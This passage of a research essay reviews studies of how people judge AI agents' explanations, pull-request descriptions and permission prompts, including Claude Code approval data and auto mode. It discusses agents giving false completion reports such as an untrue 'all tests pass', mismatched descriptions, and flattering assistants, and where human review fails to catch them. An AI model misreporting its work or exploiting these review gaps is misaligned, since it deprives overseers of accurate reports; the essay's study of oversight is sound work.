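where c is the cost of the check, q the chance that the action is faulty and d the share of faults that the check catches. With k = 5, a 10% chance of a fault and a check that catches everything, the operator should spend up to 0.5, or half the value of a correct action. A success message in that example cut the chance of a fault to about 6.6%, which lowers the limit to 0.33. An operator who responds sensibly to content will therefore check less after good news. The faults that slip through as a result will look much like those of an operator whom the mere presence of text has reassured.

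To test the argument, Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited 731 people online to solve mazes with a simulated AI. Each maze had four exits, only one of them correct. The AI's suggested exit was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in a pilot. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, that path ran through a wall.

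In 10-by-10 mazes, the highlighted path did not change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. The researchers had predicted that people would accept fewer in 25-by-25 mazes, but they found no clear reduction. In 50-by-50 mazes, which are slow to solve without help, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the AI's answer.

The researchers then gave a new group the same path as written directions ("left, up, right, up" and so on). In both medium and large mazes, these people accepted more wrong suggestions than those with the highlighted path, and did no better or worse than people with no explanation. Written directions are fairly close to an agent's list of steps, since they contain all the information but are tedious to follow. If the mere presence of text won acceptance, these directions should have raised overreliance above the level seen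 with no explanation, and Vasconcelos and colleagues saw no sign that they did. That comparison was exploratory, though, and overreliance was already high in the large mazes, which left less room for text to raise it.

Two smaller groups got explanations that made errors more obvious. For one group, the path stopped at the wall. For the other, it turned blue beyond the wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw the blue version, with about three wrong suggestions each, so the true acceptance rate could well be several per cent. Still, this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people accept whatever comes with an explanation. In a separate study of 114 people, overreliance fell when the bonus for a correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. In the last study, participants gave up more pay for a highlighted path than for a written one, although the sums were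 ten cents or less.

The mazes suit the argument unusually well because the wall is on the same screen as the path, and the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a path that revealed the error. An agent's false "all tests pass" contains no such evidence, so the operator has to open the log, look for a test run and read its output. Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to keep trust out of the experiment by referring to the system only as "the AI", calling its answers suggestions and telling participants nothing about its accuracy. That is a sensible way to isolate the effect of effort, but it removes much of the trust that a fluent, confident report might add.

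If the argument carries over to agents, reviewers' sensitivity to accuracy should vary between claims in the same report. A reviewer can check "I edited three files" by glancing at the list of changed files, but checking "The parser now handles time zones correctly" might take an hour. I expect few reviewers to catch the second claim when it is false, however much they care about the truth.

### Senseless and bogus explanations

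In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that a bad explanation could do worse than none, which would not happen if people rewarded an AI system simply for explaining itself. They showed 60 students 40 photographs of cats and dogs, each with a label from a simulated classifier. The labels were 95% correct for some students and 70% correct for the others. At each level of accuracy, one group saw only the labels. A second group also saw red boxes around telling features such as eyes, ears and snout, which the system had supposedly used. A third group saw the boxes around trees in the background or nondescript patches of fur instead.

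Afterwards, the students predicted whether the system would label each of 50 new photographs correctly. Those who had seen the senseless boxes expected fewer correct labels than those who had seen sensible boxes (p < 0.01) or none (p < 0.001), even though the researchers had fixed how often the system was right. The type of explanation accounted for a little over a quarter of the variation in how far these predictions were from the true accuracy. When the students estimated the accuracy directly as a percentage, the effect was smaller (13% of the variation), and the senseless boxes did significantly worse than no boxes but not significantly worse than sensible ones. Sensible boxes did not raise perceived accuracy above the level without an explanation on either measure.

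This counts against a general presence effect, but the senseless boxes still conveyed information, so they were not placebos. A box around a tree indicated that the system had recognised a dog by the tree, which is a fair reason to expect mistakes on other photographs. The students responded to that information, arguably correctly.

Participants responded to whether the explanation made sense to a person, which can differ from whether it was true. Nourani and colleagues point out that a classifier may really rely on a patch of grass, in which case the accurate explanation looks absurd. A false explanation that pointed to the animal's ears would presumably not have lowered participants' opinion of the system. Reviewers who judge agents' accounts this way would mark an agent down for honestly describing a clumsy method, and might well approve the same work if the agent invented a tidier account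 of it.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, tested explanations that sounded sensible but had no connection with the AI's answers. Eighty people online looked at the lyrics of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries, heard 20 seconds of each and guessed whether each song had come first or last. They then saw an AI's predictions, which were right half the time, and could change their answers. Half the participants also got a written explanation of each prediction. To produce these explanations, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and asked ChatGPT to explain the prediction as though that line had decided it.

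Seven of the 40 people with explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 without. The difference could easily be due to chance (two-sided Fisher p ≈ 0.59), and its 95% interval runs from about 25 percentage points fewer switchers with explanations to 10 points more. An effect as large as the 33 points at the photocopier is therefore unlikely, but a modest presence effect is possible. The set-up also discouraged switching, because everyone had committed to an answer first. In both groups, people switched in only about 8% of disagreements. The group with explanations also had less reason to switch, because it happened to have done better on its own (70% correct against 63%).

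There is little sign that these people saw through the explanations. Among the 31 who completed a trust questionnaire, those given explanations reported slightly more trust, with a median score of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. Most of the people asked about the explanations called them plausible. The researchers had told participants that the AI knew only the artist, country and lyrics, yet nobody remarked that some explanations praised the singer's delivery. Noticing this contradiction would have taken almost no effort, so it is evidently not enough for a message to be easy to check if people have no particular reason to look.

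### Wrong scores next to the right evidence

An operator who can see the changed files beside an agent's report is better able to judge the report, because they can check it against the files. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) studied a similar arrangement in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asking 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Each page showed a CV and an algorithm's score for the applicant's suitability, from 0% to 100%. Three scores were accurate, going by the earlier judgements of six psychology graduate students, and three were 40% too low.

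Participants' own ratings differed from the accurate scores by an average of 14.7 points and from the inaccurate ones by 26.9. This could happen without anyone noticing an error, because a person who judged from the CV and ignored the algorithm would also land further from a wrong score than from a right one. But the result does mean that people were not just copying the algorithm's scores, and that accuracy affected what they did when they had evidence of their own.

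Hunsicker and colleagues think violated expectations are an important part of the process. After each applicant, participants rated how well the score matched their expectations, and inaccurate scores surprised them more than accurate ones (3.36 against 2.74 on a five-point scale). In a statistical model, this surprise accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.3-point gap. However, the researchers did not manipulate surprise, and they gave it this central role only after preregistering a different model. The idea is still plausible, because a false report is easiest to catch when it contradicts something the reader already believes. An operator who has not looked at the code will have few beliefs that a false report could contradict.

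Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had affected the score. For the wrong scores, the researchers had shifted the bars downwards as well. One chart showed a strongly negative effect for the final grade, although the grade on the CV was above average. People who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who did not, even though the charts should have made those scores easier to spot. The charts made little difference when the scores were right. People with charts felt they understood the algorithm better, but its mistakes surprised them no more than they surprised people without charts.

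The verification-cost argument can explain why the charts didn't help, because comparing five bars with a CV is about as much work as judging the CV, but it explains less well why they did harm. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that an explanation may convince people just by being available, regardless of its content. It is equally plausible that the bars added claims in support of the low score, and that someone who believed those claims had more reason to believe the score. The study had no group with an uninformative chart, which would be needed to tell these two readings apart. The finding also comes from an exploratory analysis, so I would not put much weight on either reading until somebody repeats it.

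### Agents' descriptions of their code changes

All these participants judged mazes, pets, songs or invented applicants. Developers on GitHub, a website where people share and maintain software, make real decisions about agents' work. An agent submits a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code with a title and description, and the project's maintainers merge or close it.

Reviewers' responses are associated with what a description contains. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) analysed 80,000 pull requests and found that the best predictor of acceptance was a statement of what kind of feedback the author wanted. This finding does not show whether reviewers respond to a description's accuracy.

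Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) address accuracy more directly in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They scored 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents for how well the description matched the code. The score combines whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the file types it mentions changed, and whether its wording fits the type of task. By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had a clear mismatch. Maintainers accepted 28.3% of these and 80.0% of the rest.

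A gap of 52 points looks like strong evidence that reviewers punish inaccurate accounts. The breakdown by agent makes it much less impressive.

| Agent | Accepted with a clear mismatch (number submitted) | Accepted otherwise (number submitted) |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 3.4% (234) | 59.4% (2,441) |
| OpenAI Codex | 62.5% (128) | 87.2% (16,651) |
| Cursor | 67.7% (31) | 73.3% (651) |
| Devin | 45.5% (11) | 58.3% (2,880) |
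| Claude Code | 50.0% (2) | 69.3% (218) |
| All five | 28.3% (406) | 80.0% (22,841) |
| All except Copilot (recalculated) | 62% (172) | 82% (20,400) |

Copilot submitted 234 mismatched pull requests, more than half of the total, and maintainers accepted only 8 of them. Excluding Copilot's requests, maintainers accepted 107 of 172 mismatched requests (about 62%) and about 82% of the others, which narrows the gap in acceptance rates from 52 percentage points to 20.

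The mix of agents does not explain the remaining gap. If maintainers had accepted those 172 requests at each agent's usual rate, they would have accepted about 142. Codex accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the shortfall. Mismatched requests from Cursor, Devin and Claude Code also did somewhat worse, but the numbers are small enough for chance to explain the differences. Gong and colleagues likewise still found the association after controlling for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change in a regression.

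Copilot's mismatched requests probably did so badly partly because of the way the product works. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent uses better branch names and pull request titles* (2025), Copilot opens a draft pull request when it starts a task, before there is any code to review. If the run then fails, it can leave behind a description of planned work and no changes. Such failures appear in other data too, and *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) excluded 49 of 7,689 Copilot pull requests because at least one run had timed out or crashed before doing anything. Descriptions could also go out of date. Until July 2025, Copilot did not revise them as it responded to feedback, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent keeps pull request titles and bodies up to date* (2025).

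The mismatches that Gong and colleagues sorted by hand fit this explanation. Of Copilot's mismatches, 74% were descriptions that claimed changes the code did not contain. The researchers advise reviewers to check that the change is not empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) or phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". Reviewers can spot these signs without comparing the description with the code. Even a maintainer who never read descriptions would close a pull request with no code in it.

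Maintainers also sometimes close pull requests without judging their merits. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), 228 of 600 rejected agent pull requests (38%) had received no meaningful human review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found visible signs of agent failure in only 126 of 353 rejections. Another 110 had reasons such as duplicated or superseded work, and 117 had no visible reason. In Gong and colleagues' data, mismatched requests drew fewer reviews than others (an average of 0.42 against 0.74) and fewer comments. Maintainers seem more likely to have passed over these requests than to have read them closely and found false claims.

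The Codex result is more interesting because maintainers accepted most of its mismatched requests and the gap was still 25 points. Most of the Codex mismatches sorted by hand had descriptions that contained too little, with 42% understating the scope of the change and 40% having placeholder or incomplete text. Maintainers also took longer to merge the mismatched requests they accepted, an average of 38.6 hours against 5.7 for the rest. Both findings are what we would expect if thin descriptions win less approval than informative ones and leave reviewers with more to work out for themselves. But the study is observational, and none of its controls measures whether the code worked. An agent that leaves boilerplate in its description may also have written worse code, and maintainers may have rejected the requests for that reason.

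The score is a rough measure. Gong and colleagues checked it against 600 pull requests that two of them had labelled by hand. About 74% of the pull requests it flagged were clear mismatches, and it found about 55% of the clear mismatches in the sample. It can also penalise a short, accurate description of a large change.

The larger problem for operators is that the score doesn't measure most of what makes a completion report dangerous. Suppose an agent edits a date parser and its test file, then writes two paragraphs that end with "all tests pass" when three tests fail. The pull request counts as consistent because the description's length suits the change, the file types match and the wording fits a bug fix. Maintainers' decisions on cases like this are included in the 80%, but the study gives no separate acceptance rate for well-written descriptions with one false claim. It is reasonable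 evidence that crude mismatches go with rejection, especially when the change is empty or the description is boilerplate. The verification-cost argument suggests that acceptance of a false claim depends on whether the project runs its tests automatically and shows the result beside the description. If it does, a reviewer can catch the false claim at a glance; otherwise, somebody has to run the tests.

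## The case that approval is mostly habit

On a third view, most operators decide without reading the agent's account, although both earlier views assume they read it. They have approved hundreds of requests without anything going wrong, so when the next one appears they click "approve" and return to what they were doing. If so, the message has little effect on their decision.

Approving without reading can be a reasoned choice. By the earlier rule, a check is worth making only if it takes less effort than q × d × k. Suppose one request in a thousand is faulty, reading the request always reveals the fault, and approving a faulty action does 50 times as much harm as approving a correct one does good. Reading is then worth at most a twentieth of what a correct action gains. An operator who has decided that reading isn't worth the effort will look just like one who approves from habit until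 the requests become more dangerous, when only the first will start reading again.

### Dialogs, warnings and automation

People were clicking through software's requests long before AI agents existed. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool different versions of a consent dialog. The more a dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. They were less likely to consent when the wording was polite or the button labels presented the choice as voluntary. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that licence agreements had trained people to accept anything similar. If so, the look of the screen triggers the habit, and an agent's message could still affect approval by making a request look routine or unusual.

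The evidence from browser warnings is more hopeful. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded responses to more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through between 7% and 23% of warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites. For warnings about faulty certificates, which browsers check to verify a site's identity, the rate was 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Repetition may explain part of the gap, because Firefox saved a user's exceptions by default, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Chrome users also clicked through warnings about the most common certificate error more often than warnings about expired certificates (82% against 57%), and did so faster.

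Akhawe and Felt take the last result as a sign of warning fatigue, but it could also mean that people have learned which warnings to believe. Warnings about malicious sites are nearly always right, while certificate warnings often come from harmless sites that are misconfigured. An agent's permission prompts are more like the certificate warnings, since most of the actions they interrupt are harmless. Approving a prompt also lets work the operator requested continue, whereas a browser warning is meant to make the user turn back.

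Inattention also has causes other than repetition. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on automated systems in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. This complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. Operators often run an agent so that they can do something else, which could make them inattentive even to the first request of the day.

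### What Claude Code's users approve

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Almost half of active command-line users have also written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance, and most of those rules are broad enough to let nearly anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Operators give these advance approvals before the agent has written anything, so its messages cannot influence them.

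A 97% approval rate is compatible with careful review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 3% deserved rejection. To find out whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. About 17% stopped it when it appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% of testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

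This is strong evidence that people can approve a dangerous action even when the signs of danger are in front of them. The command was on the screen, so testers could check it without opening a log or running a test. This counts against the idea that reviewers miss faults mainly because checking takes too much effort, although testers still had to understand the command to see the danger.

The study has important limits. Anthropic was comparing people with its own product, an automated check called auto mode, in a post explaining why it was making auto mode the default. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, but a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands auto mode or the testers blocked in the study.

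The missing figure also makes the decline over a session hard to interpret. If testers approved 97% of harmless prompts throughout, their d′ fell from about 0.9 early on to 0.2 after 50 prompts, so by then they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If they were approving 99% of harmless prompts by that point, their d′ was still about 0.7, and most of the decline came from a growing readiness to approve. Testers who reached 50 prompts quickly may also have been less careful from the start.

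The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so a dangerous command threatened nothing they cared about. They also knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not on what. Akhawe and Felt describe a similar problem in laboratory research on browser warnings. In one experiment with a bank website, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning, but only 36% of those who had entered their own login details did. In another, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue. Operators working on their own code would probably stop more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but it is hard to say how many more.

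Anthropic also examined real sessions its safety systems had flagged. Of those that used manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is rough because users chose their own settings and a model graded the harm. Some of the harmful actions may also have run without a prompt, under a rule the user had set earlier.

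### Signs that people still discriminate

People do much better in a short session with requests they can understand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action approved 94.1% of the necessary ones and blocked 59.6% of the others. That gives a d′ of about 1.8, compared with 1.26 for the conventional prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study.

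Approval also depended heavily on the action. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount involved. But Yan's participants saw 18 prompts, and a developer may see that many in a morning. The result shows that people can discriminate between actions while a task is fresh, but not how long they continue to do so.

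Developers give mixed accounts of how carefully they review agents' requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that a third of those asked about permissions had become less careful over time. One interviewee had "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Yet 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write files, delete them or gain higher privileges, which is consistent with saving attention for the requests that need it. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approval may come from fatigue or deadlines, so a tool should not treat it as a lasting preference.

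Other answers fit that sensible version of inattention less well. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, not significantly lower than the 67% among everyone else. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents approved without close review more often than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. Both surveys rely on self-reports, which may understate inattention.

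### Why overall approval rates cannot reveal a message effect

If operators already approve 97% of requests, a message can raise the rate by at most 3 points. It could add at most 13.6 points for the planted dangerous commands, which 86.4% of testers approved, and about 5 points for testers late in a session. A small increase in these rates would therefore be poor evidence that messages have little influence.

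When approval is already high, the same shift in reviewers' threshold produces a smaller rise in approval, which is harder to detect. In the invented example earlier, narration raised approval of faulty actions from 40% to 55%. In signal detection terms, that is a threshold shift of 0.38 standard deviations. The same shift would raise approval from 86.4% to about 93%, or from 95% to about 98%. With one decision from each person, an experiment would need about 170 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 40%, 330 for the rise from 86.4% and 660 for the rise from 95%.

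Overall approval rates can also hide the effect of messages on faulty actions, because most requests are harmless. If one action in a hundred is faulty and messages raise approval of faulty actions by 15 percentage points, total approval rises by only 0.15 points. A company could track its overall approval rate for months without noticing that its users were approving many more faulty actions.

The ceiling limits only how much a message can raise approval. An honest message such as "this will delete the production database" could still lower it a great deal, and if it didn't, that would be good evidence for habit. The tester study comes close to this test, since the danger was visible in the command and most people approved it anyway. But Anthropic did not vary what the agent wrote around the command. Some testers may have approved because the agent's earlier messages had reassured them,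 and not just out of habit. Only a comparison with a silent agent could separate the effect of reassurance from that of habit.

### People reject plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, thirteen times the rate for permission prompts. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that operators approve whatever they are shown. Plans are rarer than permission prompts and affect more of the later work, so people have more reason to read them.

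However, people may read less carefully than the difference suggests. Perhaps plans need changing more often than commands, in which case equally careful reviewers would reject more of them. Rejecting a plan is also easy, because the agent has not done the work yet and the operator only has to ask for something different.

An operator can reject a plan without finding anything false in it. If they asked for a small repair and the agent plans to rewrite the whole module, they can see the problem by comparing the plan with what they wanted. Wu and colleagues found that developers most often stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. These are mostly disagreements about what to do. To notice that "all tests pass" is false, an operator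 has to compare the agent's account with its actual work, and a high rejection rate for plans is little evidence that operators do this.

A very small study suggests that operators' attention may fall between the plan and the finished work. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use the coding agent Cline to write a script that copied data between Excel files. Three read the plan closely and the fourth skimmed it. Once Cline started producing code and messages, two looked away from the screen, and another made the remark that gave the paper its title. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first one did.

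The engineer who refused to read everything still noticed inconsistencies in the output and kept prompting Cline until they were gone, so ignoring the agent's text did not mean accepting its work. An Excel file is easy to inspect, though, and inspecting it would not reveal a fault that appeared only with unusual data. Four people doing one low-stakes task cannot show how common this is, but their behaviour fits the gap between plans and permission prompts in Anthropic's data.

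### What is left for people to judge

Operators will see fewer routine prompts, whatever their reason for approving them. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which a classifier judges each action instead of the operator. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the operator. The program returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Cursor has launched a similar feature, and Gomes and McPeak, who introduced it, also give the reason that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

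*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, describes two other ways to reduce approval prompts. Sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84% by confining the agent to an isolated environment where most actions can run without approval. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of a plan instead of each step. Anthropic says in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

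Operators still review plans, finished work and the occasional request that an automated check passes on to them. At Adobe, one team's agents build and verify web pages in auto mode, and engineers review the finished pull requests. At Nuro, research agents run overnight and return their pull requests by morning. Nobody watched the work, so the agent's account is the easiest way to find out what it did. The 97% figure therefore describes a decision people make less and less often, while the accuracy of completion reports matters more.

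It is unclear whether people will judge these rarer items more carefully. Yan tested an automated check that sent participants only 10 of the 18 actions for approval, including all seven that went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. Fewer prompts did not make them noticeably stricter, although a difference might take longer than one short session to appear. Finished work can also pile up. Anthropic says that teams and businesses using auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, and 69% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code.

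### Where the three views part

Approval rates for routine prompts are compatible with all three views. The views disagree, or have different consequences, on four questions:

- Does liking an account lead people to approve the work? It should if fluent messages win approval by reassuring the reader. If approval is habit, people could find one report much clearer than another and approve both equally often.
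- Do reviewers notice when an account and the work differ? If they respond to content and are merely short of time, they should notice when the evidence is close at hand. Reviewers who approve from habit should miss the difference even then.
- How often are accounts wrong? If false claims are rare, even habitual approval does limited harm. If they are common, it lets through a lot of faulty work.
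- Does a different approval screen change the result? Evidence placed beside a claim should help reviewers who find checking too expensive, but do little for those who have stopped looking.

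## Does satisfaction with an explanation turn into approval?

In the diet-app study, nine of the ten people who saw empty explanations said they trusted the algorithm, but only four accepted its salad. On the mathematics website, an empty sentence seemed to raise acceptance without raising trust. What people say about an explanation can therefore be a poor guide to how they act. Researchers still rely heavily on questionnaires, which cost much less than an experiment with planted faults. The in-car study of progress messages used only questionnaires.

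### What the questionnaires measure

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define explanation satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system. To measure it, they have users rate their agreement with eight statements on a five-point scale. The statements include that the explanation "seems complete", is "useful to my goals" and "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the tool. All eight measure the user's impression of the explanation, so an operator who believes a false "all tests pass" could agree strongly with every one.

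Satisfaction is easy to confuse with other things that researchers measure.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | Example with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings of the explanation | "This report seems complete" |
| Trust | Ratings of the system | "I can rely on this agent" |
| Understanding | Questions about how the system works or what it will do | The operator can predict when the agent's fix will fail |
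| Reliance | How often people accept the system's output | The share of changes the operator approves |
| Decision accuracy | How often people's decisions are right | The share of good changes approved and faulty ones rejected |

Approval is a form of reliance. An operator who approves everything relies on the agent completely. If 90% of the agent's actions are correct, that operator will be right 90% of the time without reading any reports.

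To test the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked eight volunteers to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good ones scored higher on average, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p just under 0.08). The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors, so a rater could have marked them down without noticing anything false. The test doesn't show how a full, well-organised explanation with one false statement would score.

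Hoffman and colleagues also expected satisfying explanations to improve performance, but presented this as a hypothesis to test. They warned that explanations can suppress curiosity and reinforce mistaken beliefs about how a system works.

Adding more questions to the questionnaire may not help much. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) found that ratings of trust, completeness and consistency were correlated with satisfaction. Several high scores may therefore reflect one good overall impression.

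### Preferring the less useful explanation

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues showed people photographs of 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on each. A simulated AI suggested an answer, which was right 75% of the time. For half of the plates, 65 of the participants saw a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and for the other half they saw four photographs of plates it had classed as similar.

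People trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients than when it showed photographs (3.68 against 3.44 out of 5), and 68% found the list more helpful. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly only 48% of the time with the list, compared with 63% with the photographs. When it was right, they did about equally well with either (81% and 78%).

Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who got it wrong after bad advice had accepted that advice, which is the equivalent of approving it. People accepted 52% of wrong suggestions with the list and 37% with the photographs. d′ was about 0.83 for the list and 1.10 for the photographs, and c was −0.46 and −0.22. The list, which people liked better, made them more likely to accept the AI's answers and worse at telling right ones from wrong ones.

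The photographs could make a mistake obvious. When the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, the participant could see that the "similar" plates held different food. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the ingredient lists took more effort to think through, and that people accepted the AI's answer to avoid it. They also suggest that people may have seen an AI as more competent because its explanations were harder to think through.

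The trust ratings would have helped a designer decide whether to include an explanation. People who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than the 19 people who saw only its answers (3.56 against 3.17), and they also got more questions right (74% against 68%). But a designer who used the ratings to choose between the two explanations would have picked the worse one.

People's preferences also depended on what they were doing. In a separate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked 183 people to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own, and 62% preferred the photographs. So did eight of eleven people who worked on the original task while thinking aloud. Both procedures make people more likely to engage with the explanation. Operators may likewise prefer one report when they know they are evaluating an agent's reports and another when they are trying to get their work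 done.

### Valuing an explanation by the decisions it changes

Another approach is to ignore what people think of an explanation and look at how it changes their decisions. Guo and colleagues define the behavioural value of an explanation as the average payoff of people's decisions when they have it, minus the average payoff when they do not:

behavioural value = B(with explanation) − B(without explanation)

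Here B depends on both the decision and whether it turns out to be right. For an operator who gains 1 from approving a correct action and loses k from approving a faulty one,

B = p × legitimate approval rate − (1 − p) × k × unsafe approval rate

where p is the share of actions that are correct. In the invented narration example, a running commentary raised approval of good actions from 90% to 95% and of faulty ones from 40% to 55%. If 90% of actions are correct, the behavioural value of the commentary is 0.045 − 0.015k. It is positive as long as a bad approval does less than three times as much harm as a good one does good. At k = 5 it is −0.03, so operators would be better off without the commentary, however much they liked it.

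Guo and colleagues used this measure to reanalyse an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Some saw highlights on the words that mattered most to a model's prediction. Others saw similar reviews as examples, and a control group saw random words highlighted.

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting of relevant words | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
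| Similar reviews | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Random highlighting | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

Random highlighting, a visual placebo, produced about 70% of the benefit of real highlighting, if the estimates are right. But the intervals overlap considerably, so it is unclear how much the choice of which words to highlight added.

It is also unclear how meaningless highlighting could help. It may have made people more willing to follow the model. Guo and colleagues note that participants were not very good at spotting deception without explanations, so following the more accurate model more often would have improved their accuracy even if they were no better at noticing its mistakes. The same willingness would lead an operator to approve more of an agent's faulty actions. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether highlighting made people follow the model more often or notice its mistakes better.

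The placebo result may also be specific to this task. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a second experiment, in which people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. None of its four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by more than about two percentage points.

### Ratings of agents and assistants

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) asked people whether an agent had done what it should, a question much closer to approval. The agents were a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three scenarios. A BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent chooses among plans that its programmers wrote, so software can work out the reasons for each action from those plans.

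One group received a full explanation of each action, a second received a shorter, contrastive explanation covering only why the agent had done one thing instead of another, and a third received none. In Winikoff's example of an agent fetching coffee, the full explanation of why it picked up its own staff card lists six reasons and the contrastive one lists two.

In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the agent had acted correctly than people who read nothing (p = 0.010 and 0.012). Correcting for the number of scenarios would raise both p-values slightly above 0.05. Trust was also slightly lower with the full explanation than with none, but not significantly. These are modest results from 104 people, but they are evidence against the idea that any explanation wins approval, whatever it says.

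When participants compared the full and contrastive explanations for those same two scenarios, they preferred the full ones. Yet the contrastive explanations produced higher trust in both agents, with median scores of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. Ratings of explanation quality, which used questions from Hoffman and colleagues, did not differ significantly between the two versions in any scenario.

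Trust scores can be unreliable too. Winikoff measured trust with a single question and a longer questionnaire. For 27 of the 131 people who passed the attention checks, the two scores differed by at least two points out of ten, and Winikoff excluded these people from the analysis. The study also had no comparison group of faulty actions, so it cannot show whether the full explanation made people more discerning or just more doubtful.

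People can also dislike an assistant without acting very differently. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one model: an "objective" version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two that flattered the user to different degrees, and an ordinary version with no special instructions. They first had a simulated user repeatedly push a wrong answer on each version. The objective version ended up with 81.9% of answers correct, the ordinary one with 59.6% and the most flattering one with 8.7%.

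The researchers then had 200 people talk to one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. People were less satisfied with the objective version than with the ordinary one (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5) and trusted it less (3.73 against 4.26). But they changed their opinion ratings about equally often, in 36% of discussions with the objective version and 38% with the ordinary one. Their confidence in their opinions fell more often with the objective version, though (14% of discussions against 4%).

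Another 198 people wrote emails and revised them using the assistant's feedback. Their final drafts were almost equal in quality with the objective and ordinary versions, differing by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 5 (95% interval from −0.13 to 0.18).

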